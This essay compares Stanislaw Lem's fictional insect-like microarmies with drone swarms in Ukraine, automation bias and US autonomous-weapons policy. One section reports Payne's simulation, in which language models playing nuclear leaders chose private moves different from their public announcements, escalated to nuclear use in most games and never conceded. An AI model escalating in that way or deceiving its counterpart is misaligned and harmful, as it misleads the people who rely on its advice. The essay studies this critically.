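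Lem says the greatest problem of unhuman warfare is distinguishing friend from foe. His engineers solve it by copying immune systems, which recognise the body's own cells by chemical markers. This works because friendly forces can carry a marker, but civilians don't carry one, and if they did, enemy soldiers would soon copy it. Lem's synsects excel at mimicry, and some of his microweapons kill everything alive.

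A person's legal status also depends on behaviour. A man with a rifle may be a combatant or a farmer guarding sheep, and a man in uniform may be a medic. Even if recognition software is equally accurate everywhere, the share of flagged people who are civilians depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose that it correctly flags 95 percent of soldiers and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians. In a trench system with 99 soldiers and one civilian, only about one flagged person in 1,900 would be a civilian. In a town with 10 soldiers and 990 civilians, it would flag 9.5 soldiers and 49.5 civilians on average, so 84 percent of those flagged would be civilians.

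Surrender is harder still. Engineers could train a drone to spare anyone with raised hands, but soldiers would then learn to raise their hands until it had passed, and a wounded man might be unable to raise his. Ukraine has dealt with the problem by having a person watch the screen. Its military released a video telling Russian soldiers how to signal to a drone and follow it into captivity, and Newser's *Ukraine Releases Instructional Video for Russian Soldiers* mentions one documented case of a soldier doing so. A soldier may have only a drone to surrender to. A captured Russian quoted in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said he had seen no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he gave himself up.

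In one reported test, drones attacked without a human operator. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that in 2024 ten of its drones flew to the front in "Terminator Mode", set to attack anything they found in a given area. There was no video link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The team later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports. The account comes largely from Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes the drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test.

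Such an attack isn't automatically illegal. The law binds the people who plan an attack, and they can distinguish soldiers from civilians beforehand by choosing a place where only enemy soldiers are. Azhnyuk's company also confines its drones to a designated zone, partly to protect civilians. But setting a zone doesn't reveal whether a civilian has just walked into it, and nobody can know before launch who will try to surrender. Artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and armies may lawfully use them. I think most lawyers would accept that the difference is that a shell lands where a gunner aimed it within a minute or so, while a drone may search for much longer and then select a particular man.

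According to the Bundestag assessment, some governments argue that machines might obey the law better than people do and commit fewer war crimes, because they never act out of anger or revenge. A machine also has no need to shoot first to save its own life, so the fearlessness of Lem's bee could have a humanitarian use. But restraint helps only if the machine can tell whom to spare. Governments have agreed on no treaty, and in November 2026 they postponed the question until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

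A weapon acting on instinct comes closest to satisfying the law when physical features are enough to identify the target. A Shahed has nobody on board, and Ukraine has closed its airspace to civilian flights, so an interceptor drone that attacks anything with a Shahed's shape and speed has little chance of killing a civilian in the air. Tanks and military radars are harder cases, since people may be standing next to them. Recognising a person on foot is not enough to establish that the law permits an attack.

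### The conversations Lem laughed at

Lem mocks the researchers of his day for programming computers to hold "stupid conversations" while the useful work was going on among the insects. Armed forces now pay for large language models, which grew out of that kind of research. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Staff officers can use such models to summarise reports, search through intelligence and draft plans. A fixed routine could not do this work, because the next question may be about a bridge, a supply contract or a speech in a foreign parliament.

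The two kinds of machine also suit different places. The largest models run in data centres and need a connection, which a jammer can cut, while a guidance module does its one job without a connection. Lem is right that intelligence is unnecessary for the final dive onto a target that somebody has already chosen. His claim fails when the weapon has to choose among people, or when the enemy has thought of something new.

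Instinct doesn't entirely replace intelligence in Lem's fictional history either. His synsects have the brains of ants, but the computers that replace his generals are good at strategy, so the intelligence has moved from the soldiers to the headquarters.

Even the soldier may not stay simple. Computing is almost free in Lem's fictional history, so giving a weapon a small mind saves little money. Size, battery power and predictable behaviour would still be reasons to do it, but the first two matter less every year on a drone large enough to carry a better computer.

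## Swarms as the fighting unit

One of Lem's synsects can do almost nothing alone, since it can carry only a tiny amount of poison or explosive. The weapon is the microarmy, which is effective only as a whole. Lem compares it to a colony of bees, in which a single bee is "nothing". He had used the idea earlier in his novel *The Invincible* (1964), where individually harmless metal flies gather into clouds that can erase the memories of people and machines.

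The synsects of a microarmy become dangerous by acting together, with no officer to direct them, whereas a rifleman in an ordinary army can shoot somebody on his own. In 1986, three years after Lem's review, the American programmer Craig Reynolds showed that such coordination can come from three simple rules. Each bird in his computer animation kept some distance from its neighbours, matched their speed and direction, and stayed near them. The birds flocked and moved around obstacles together, although none led and Reynolds had written no rule for the flock as a whole.

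### Locusts and self-assembling clouds

In Lem's history, nuclear explosions cut the links between weapons and their commanders, so a microarmy must be able to fight without instructions. Engineers build them on two principles, which Lem calls autonomy and telotropism.

An autonomous microarmy advances like a swarm of locusts. Lem writes that a real locust does people no direct harm, but a swarm can derail a train, and a tank that drives into such a swarm will slip on the crushed bodies and get stuck. Synthetic locusts are far deadlier because their designers meant them to be. They carry their whole program and need no contact with a command centre. Attacking them with nuclear weapons is like shooting at clouds, because the holes soon fill up again.

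Telotropism means roughly "turning towards a goal". A telotropic microarmy travels as scattered parts that approach from many directions and join into a working weapon only at the target. Some synsects combine into a laser that fires once. Lem's simplest example is a nuclear weapon that travels as a cloud of uranium or plutonium particles, so thin that it looks like fog. Over the target, the particles gather into a critical mass, the amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Satellites that can shoot down a missile have no single object to aim at in such a cloud.

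A locust swarm that loses a third of its members is about a third weaker, but a self-assembling bomb that loses a third of its material may fall short of critical mass and fail to explode. Its builders would therefore have to send extra material. The bomb's parts must also meet at the right place and time, which the enemy can disrupt. In *Peace on Earth*, the defender interferes with the cloud's communications and makes it condense too early.

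Lem's self-assembling nuclear bomb would almost certainly fail. Nuclear material has to come together extremely fast, or the chain reaction starts early and blows the material apart before most of the energy is released. A cloud that drifted together would at best produce a weak and very dirty explosion. The other self-assembling weapons are harder to judge because Lem hardly describes how they work.

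### Passwords and antibodies

Weapons that choose their own targets in a dense swarm must avoid attacking one another. Twentieth-century air forces challenged approaching planes by radio for a password and treated any plane that gave the wrong answer as an enemy. Lem says this method became useless but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a synsect disguised as a grain of pollen would give itself away by answering.

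In the immune systems that Lem's engineers copy, a cell checks the markers on whatever it touches, so it needs no question and answer. The body produces immune cells with a huge variety of receptors, more or less at random, and destroys most of those that react strongly to its own tissue. The remaining cells can recognise foreign material without a central list of enemies, even microbes that none of the body's ancestors ever met. Ants do something similar with scent, as members of a colony share a mixture of waxy chemicals on their skin and attack ants whose scent doesn't match.

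Both methods can fail. In autoimmune diseases, immune cells attack the body they belong to. Some beetles take on the scent of an ant colony, move into the nest and eat the young. Lem's synsects can disguise themselves too, as dust, gnats or drops of water. Recognition would therefore become an arms race, with each side copying the other's markers and changing its own.

Ukraine has taken nearly the opposite approach. Software from the company Swarmer, which coordinates groups of drones, connects to Delta, the Ukrainian forces' shared digital picture of the battlefield. Kryzhanivska (2025) reports in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* that the main difficulty is getting drones of different types to recognise one another and work together, so it makes sense to start with identical ones. A shared picture can show where friendly drones are without each drone having to inspect its neighbours, but unlike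 an immune cell, it depends on a connection.

### From wolf packs to *Slaughterbots*

Engineers experimented with groups of drones long before the war in Ukraine. According to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, experiments at MIT in 2006 took weeks to plan, and the drones relied on a ground computer. A study the next year predicted that nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles at once, even if their autonomy were perfect.

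The American defence analyst Paul Scharre made an influential case for swarms in a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security. Klare (2024), in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, quotes the report's comparison with a wolf pack, which confronts its enemy with "an ever-shifting blur of threats from all directions". Scharre expected that vehicles coordinating like this could be much more effective than the same vehicles attacking without coordination. They would vote on how to attack, using software modelled on wolves, ants and bees. Unlike the units of Lem's swarm, each of Scharre's vehicles could still do harm on its own.

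Klare worries about emergent behaviour, the patterns that arise when simple units interact, as in Reynolds's flock. He imagines a swarm overriding its safeguards and attacking its own side, or starting a nuclear escalation, but offers little evidence for either. He also cites a more modest warning, from a US government commission in 2021, that autonomous weapons may interact in untested ways. That concern is harder to dismiss, because a group of drones could go wrong even if each one had passed its tests alone.

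By 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station. In late 2016, American fighter jets released about a hundred Perdix drones, unarmed aircraft small enough to hold in one hand. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation to one another. William Roper, the official in charge, called them a collective organism with one distributed brain, a description that would also suit Lem's microarmies.

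A year later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, a salesman presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use masses of these drones to murder politicians and students. Campaigners showed the film to diplomats in Geneva to argue for a ban. Scharre, who had recommended swarms to the Pentagon, replied that the film was unrealistic and that defences against small drones already existed, but Russell and several colleagues disagreed.

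The film's drones are closer in size to synsects than the attack drones now common in Ukraine are, and, as in Lem's history, nobody knows who sent them. However, each one can kill by itself. The film is frightening mainly because such weapons would be cheap and could pick out individuals, and it would be almost as frightening if the drones never communicated.

### Three drones and a trench

In September 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian troops were attacking with groups of drones that coordinated with each other using Swarmer's software. The troops had first used it about a year earlier to lay mines, according to Kryzhanivska. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. Swarmer had tested it with 25 drones and planned a test with more than 100.

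*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article based on the *Journal*'s report, describes a swarm in which people choose the targets and the drones divide up the attack. The operator sets a zone, and a reconnaissance drone films it. The operator then marks targets in the video and orders the strike. Two bomber drones decide between themselves which of them attacks and when, depending on their distance from the target and how much battery power and how many bombs they have left. They keep attacking until the software recognises that they have destroyed the target.

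The operator can also call off the attack. But to reduce the risk of enemy interference, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute. If a soldier in the trench puts up his hands, the operator could apparently have to wait almost a minute to send the order to stop.

The software also saves labour. A mission that used to take nine people now takes three: a planner, an operator and a navigator. With three drones, that is still one person per drone.

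Sources seem to disagree on how common these attacks are. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms a "battlefield staple", whereas RUSI finds that armies have not used them on any meaningful scale in Ukraine and prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform". Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, do not say how many of the missions involved drones coordinating an attack. Even if all of them did, the total for two and a half years would be about the same as the number of drone strikes Ukraine counted in January 2026 alone, which was 105,800 according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026).

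### Shooting one down

When defenders shoot down one drone in a swarm, another takes over its target. If the drones are only flying at the same time, no other drone takes over and the target survives. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) uses this ability to adapt to losses as one of its tests of a swarm and concludes that neither Russia nor Ukraine has yet passed those tests on a large scale.

Russia's raids with hundreds of Shaheds are not swarms by this test. The drones generally follow routes that planners assigned, and no public evidence shows them reassigning targets in flight. RUSI mentions evidence that salvos of hundreds are less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacks software to plan them well. The 117 drones that attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 were not a swarm either. Their success came from eighteen months of human preparation. Chinese drone light shows, which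 people sometimes take as a preview of war, also fail the test because programmers fix every movement in advance.

Drones can also exchange signals without making decisions together. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Russian strike on a business centre in Kyiv in September 2026. While one drone attacked, a second circled above, filming the strike and passing signals between the first drone and its distant pilot. The network let the pilot steer from much farther away, so it extended human control rather than replacing it. Russia has also developed a system that supposedly lets one operator control up to ten attack drones, according to the *unmanned tech brief inaugural edition* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

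A Ukrainian system for carrying supplies by drone is a borderline case. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the group's drones from colliding. The drones fly there by themselves, but the operator takes over each one for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. From the ministry's description, the drones do not seem to negotiate with one another.

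In an American demonstration in 2026, by contrast, a human operator gave each drone its own spot to hit, which left the drones little to decide together. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, describes how five small drones from the company Auterion took off in formation from a cornfield in Maryland. On a screen, the operator marked five spots on an old British tank and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another with chalk instead of explosives.

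Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defines swarming more strictly. He told Janes that it means coordinating several drones at once to strike a target with no operator involved. Swarmer's groups would not qualify, because a person still orders the strike. That definition seems too strict to me because it rules out human approval, and drones could still act as a swarm after a person approved the strike.

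### Batteries and radios

Robin Murphy, who studies rescue robots at Texas A&M University, liked the ideas in Lem's novel. But in Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), she writes that Lem "hand waves" over engineering limits such as power and communication. Both problems get worse as machines get smaller or more numerous.

The first problem with shrinking a drone is that it can carry much less. If its length falls to a tenth and its proportions stay the same, its volume falls to a thousandth, and the weight it can carry falls by roughly the same factor. If a drone 30 centimetres across carries one kilogram, a version 3 centimetres across would carry one gram, and one the size of an ant, at 3 millimetres, would carry a milligram. A million ant-sized drones could deliver the same kilogram, but a million tiny explosions spread over a tank would not have the same effect as one large explosion.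 This is presumably why Lem's synsects creep into engines and gun barrels. Telotropism would also help by bringing the small charges together.

Smaller drones generally have shorter ranges. They have less weight to lift, which in theory could make up for their smaller batteries, but small wings and propellers are less efficient, small motors waste more energy, and cameras and radios take up a larger share of the weight, leaving less for the battery. Small drones are also slow, and one that flies at three metres per second makes no progress against a light breeze of the same speed. Even the common attack drones in Ukraine, which weigh a few pounds according to Vernon in *Fighting for Survival*, have a range of only 10 to 30 kilometres.

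Real locusts can travel a hundred kilometres or more in a day, but they mostly go where the wind takes them, and they need to eat to keep flying. The crops they destroy are their fuel, but Lem mentions those crops only in a footnote, as a kind of damage he is leaving aside. A synthetic locust would find nothing to eat on a battlefield unless its designers had found a way to fuel it there, a problem Lem never raises.

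He does have a partial answer on communication, because his autonomous microarmies need no link to headquarters. Their members still have to coordinate, though, and the traffic can grow quickly. If every drone in a group of *n* exchanges messages with every other, the number of links is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If every drone in a swarm communicates directly with every other, three drones need 3 links, eight need 28, and a hundred need 4,950. Reynolds's simulated birds avoid this growth by responding only to their neighbours. If each drone communicates with just six others, a hundred drones need about 300 links. But a drone that receives messages only from its neighbours may be informed too late that another part of the group has already destroyed the target. Early swarm missions in Ukraine overloaded their networks, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

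Many real drones also need an outside link, which Lem's locusts can do without. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a SpaceX satellite communications service, disrupted Ukrainian crews who were hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* for 7–13 November 2026 notes that after three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed.

### Did Lem foresee drones?

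In June 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted several of these passages under the title *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones*. The post consists almost entirely of quotations, and its only argument is in the title. Taken literally, the title credits Lem with foreseeing something that already existed. Israel had used small uncrewed aircraft against Syrian air defences in Lebanon in 1982, the year before he published the review.

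Lem did foresee that cheap, expendable flying machines would take over much of the fighting. Drones now carry out about 90 percent of Ukraine's strikes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Lem's flying synsect combines "plane, pilot, and missile" in one small body. An attack drone that can steer itself into its target comes fairly close to that, though a human pilot usually flies it most of the way.

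He was also partly right that people would have to leave the battlefield. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, over four times as many as in January. The missions include carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, jobs that used to expose soldiers to drones. But infantry still hold trenches on both sides, whereas Lem's front lines disappear completely and his soldiers are as helpless as Roman legionaries under machine-gun fire.

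Weapons that need no command link are beginning to appear. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* for 28 November–4 December 2026 reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years but does not yet exist. Such drones would fit Lem's principle of autonomy even if they never coordinated.

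Other parts of his forecast look much worse. No army has weapons that assemble themselves over a target, and the closest thing is several drones arriving from different directions at about the same time. Lem's microarmies easily get through every defence, whereas Ukraine shoots down most Shaheds. Some drones are also getting bigger. A Ukrainian officer quoted in the December brief says that medium-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms are outdated for attacking supply lines, and that those now in use carry 20 kilograms or more.

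The largest difference is in the fighting unit. Lem's microarmy is powerful because its members are individually worthless, but a single $400 drone can destroy a helicopter. Drones were therefore useful in Ukraine long before they could cooperate, and armies could buy millions of them without waiting for swarms to work.

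## How people lose command of their armies

In "The Upside-Down Evolution", people lose command of their armies by handing one job after another to machines, each time for fear of falling behind an enemy who may be doing the same. No machine turns on its makers. The only rebels are human, and they include career officers who have lost their jobs to computers and joined the terrorist underground. Miniature police hidden in cracks in the wallpaper of the rebels' headquarters crush the revolt. The designers of these police copied a cockroach whose fine hairs detect the air moved by approaching enemies.

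### From the corporal to the cabinet

Armies stop using human soldiers first, since a microarmy would kill them in seconds. Corporals and sergeants go next because they have nothing to do in an army of synsects (synthetic insects). Governments keep people in the highest posts a little longer, but computers are better at strategy and eventually replace even field marshals. Machines then take over the design of new weapons.

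Politicians keep their jobs but lose their real power. Lem writes that even in the twentieth century they could not follow everything that happened in their own countries, so they relied on advisers, who contradicted one another. Parties brought in computers to help, and the politicians realized too late that they had become "the mouthpieces of their computers". They believed they were reasoning for themselves, but the computer centres had already processed the material they reasoned from.

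The parties then drop the advisers as unnecessary middlemen. They campaign on having the best computer, and the winner's machine sometimes becomes a minister without portfolio. When two computers disagree, the government officially decides, but it really asks a third computer. The most important people are now the programmers, who swear an oath of loyalty that doesn't work very well. Critics call the system "computerocracy". (In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, put an AI system called Diella in charge of public procurement, with the title of minister. Rama remained responsible for it.)

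Lem says that fear of the other side, rather than any decision by governments and generals, led countries to put everything into new weapons. But people still had to approve each stage, and somebody could have refused, though refusing alone was dangerous. Suppose two rival countries would both rather keep their human generals. If only one keeps them, it loses to the other's better planning. Each therefore replaces its generals whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with armies that nobody can direct. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Peace on Earth*, countries too poor to automate can still fight with live soldiers, but only against equally outdated opponents.

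People in Lem's history lose control in three ways. Events move too fast for anyone to intervene, the army becomes too complex to understand, and people approve whatever the machine puts in front of them. Lem doesn't separate the three, but a government would need a different remedy for each.

### Lightning-fast mistakes

"Lightning-fast systems made lightning-fast mistakes," Lem writes of the missile defences that come before the synsects. A general could make up for an error by sending in reserves when a battle lasted for days, but he has no time to do that when a fraction of a second decides whether a city survives.

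Paul Scharre, who had argued for swarms in 2014, described a modern version of this danger in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In what he calls a flash war, two countries' autonomous weapons react to each other so quickly that fighting starts or spreads before anyone decides that it should. The name comes from the flash crash, a sudden collapse of the American stock market on 6 May 2010.

That afternoon an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the stock market. The firm had set the program to sell in proportion to recent trading volume and to ignore the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about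 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell as low as about 9 percent below the previous day's close, then regained more than half of that loss within half an hour.

Each of these programs followed its owner's instructions, and the crash came from their effects on one another. Testing each program separately would not have revealed the problem. Armies are in a worse position than traders because they cannot test their weapons against the enemy's real ones before a war. The US commission that Klare cites warned that such interactions could escalate a conflict unintentionally.

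The crash ended after the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two countries at war have no similar institution that can stop them both, and the deaths can't be undone.

Still, the comparison exaggerates how fast a war can move. A Shahed flies at less than 200 kilometres an hour, and even an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A flash war is most likely where the weapons are already close together, as when armed drones patrol both sides of a disputed border, or where the attack travels through computer networks. Even then, the machines would probably start only a skirmish, and people would have to decide to turn it into a war.

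People also lose command of their armies if governments automate retaliation. Lem mentions a "dead man's revenge", in which a destroyed country strikes back automatically. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union introduced a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

### An army like a forest

Lem's officers lose command because their armies become too complex for them. Lem compares a microarmy to all the plants and animals of a habitat, with their rivalries and partnerships, and says that the wisdom of a whole university senate would not be enough even to inspect it.

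But no general knows what each of 100,000 human soldiers is doing either. He gives his subordinates an aim and lets them work out how to achieve it. This works because they understand what he wants, report trouble and sometimes object to a foolish order. A synsect with the brain of an ant can do none of this. A computer could summarize the army's condition for the general, but he would then depend on the summary.

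People interfere in ecosystems they don't understand, and the results are often bad. In 1935 Australian sugar scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young to eat the beetles in the cane fields. The toads did little to the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. A commander who released one of Lem's microarmies would have about as much control as the scientists had. He could choose where and when to release it, but he couldn't predict everything that followed or call the army back.

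The sociologist Charles Perrow published a related theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a year after Lem's review. He argued that complexity is most dangerous in a tightly coupled system, where one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. A leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reduced the emergency cooling that the reactor needed.

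Perrow's theory suggests that an army can tolerate considerable complexity as long as it has slack, such as time limits on its weapons or empty ground between its units. It also helps explain why Lem's problem has not yet appeared in Ukraine, where swarms usually consist of three drones. An operator can follow three drones, and if one goes wrong, the mistake ends when its battery runs out.

### Twenty seconds per target

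Lem's politicians lose power simply by accepting their computers' recommendations. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's suggestions and stop looking for evidence against them.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in 1999 that students in a simple flight simulation relied too much on a computer aid. The aid usually alerted them to events that needed their attention, and all the students, with or without the aid, had gauges that were always right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 percent took it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

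Soldiers have made the same mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing the two airmen aboard.

People don't always defer, though. In September 1983, shortly before Lem's review appeared, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had a few minutes to think, and he could check the warning against what he already knew about nuclear war.

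Officers who use AI to choose targets may have neither advantage. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. According to the officers, the system was right about 90 percent of the time in a sample check.

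One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of those people did not belong on the list. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

American officers have aimed for a similar pace. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, described an Army corps that wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. About 20 people could do work that had occupied some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate, each of the 20 would have 72 seconds per decision.

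More time would help only if the officer had something else to check. The students in the flight simulation could have checked the gauges, but everything Lem's politicians know has already passed through the computer. An officer who spends ten minutes on a target file assembled by software may just become more confident in it. The officer's approval would then count as human control on paper, even though the software had in effect made the choice.

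### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Leaders may soon get some of their advice from language models, which defence ministries are already exploring for use in crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how such models handle a nuclear confrontation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

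On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move in public and chose one in private, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which made the move one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

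At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and at least one threatened a full-scale nuclear attack in 76 percent. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by turning a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into the most extreme one. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had planned tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets".

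GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons without one and lost every game against the other models, but when there was a deadline it used them every time and won 75 percent of its games. A government that tested such an adviser only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The rules rewarded escalation with territory and took no account of deaths. The models' instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they were tied to particular scenarios. No human players faced the same situations for comparison,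 although an earlier study that Payne cites found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced the three in the experiment.

Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Lem's politicians never formally give up the power to decide either. A leader who relied on one of these models would have received very different advice depending on which company made it and whether the question mentioned a deadline.

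### Rules set beforehand

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a person can control a weapon without approving every shot. American warships with the Aegis air defence system can work this way. Officers write rules in advance for which approaching objects the system may fire at on its own, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction, and they decide when to switch this mode on. A missile that appears over the horizon may hit the ship within half a minute. An officer who thought about the rule the day before has arguably used more judgement than one who has a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

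People under pressure also make mistakes. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, became convinced that it was a fighter descending to attack them.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argues that a machine doesn't have to behave perfectly to behave better than human soldiers. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

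I find the argument convincing for warships but much less so for infantry. The computers on the *Vincennes* measured altitude better than the crew did, but nothing suggests that they could have judged whether a pilot meant harm. Rules set beforehand also depend on what their writers foresaw. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was applying its rules, and a friendly jet happened to fit them. An officer who can predict what a weapon will meet, and can switch it off, may keep real command without watching every shot. Nobody could predict enough to write the rules for a microarmy as complex as a forest.

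### What American policy requires

American policy mostly relies on rules of this kind. The Pentagon issued the main document, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the people who use these weapons must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

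The directive's account of what goes wrong is similar to Lem's. Its list of possible causes of failure, which the Federation of American Scientists published in 2012, begins with human error and includes lost communications, faulty code and enemy hacking, but not machines with plans of their own.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if faster deployment meant less testing or less room for human judgement. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and the 2023 version applies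 until the Pentagon replaces it.

The wording of the update will matter. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* complained that people use "autonomous weapon" and several related terms interchangeably. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain, from finding a target to attacking it. The present definition depends on whether the weapon selects its own target, so it leaves out software that gives an officer a list of people to approve as targets, however quick the approval.

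On 30 September Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth of the US military's top-level combatant commands (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The project's leaders set deadlines for it two months later (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). For now, autonomous weapons seem likely to create a post for a general, although Lem expected them to put generals out of work.

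### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, one of the four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in 2025, let the military use its Claude models, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, says he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept and the company refused on the 26th. The next day Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

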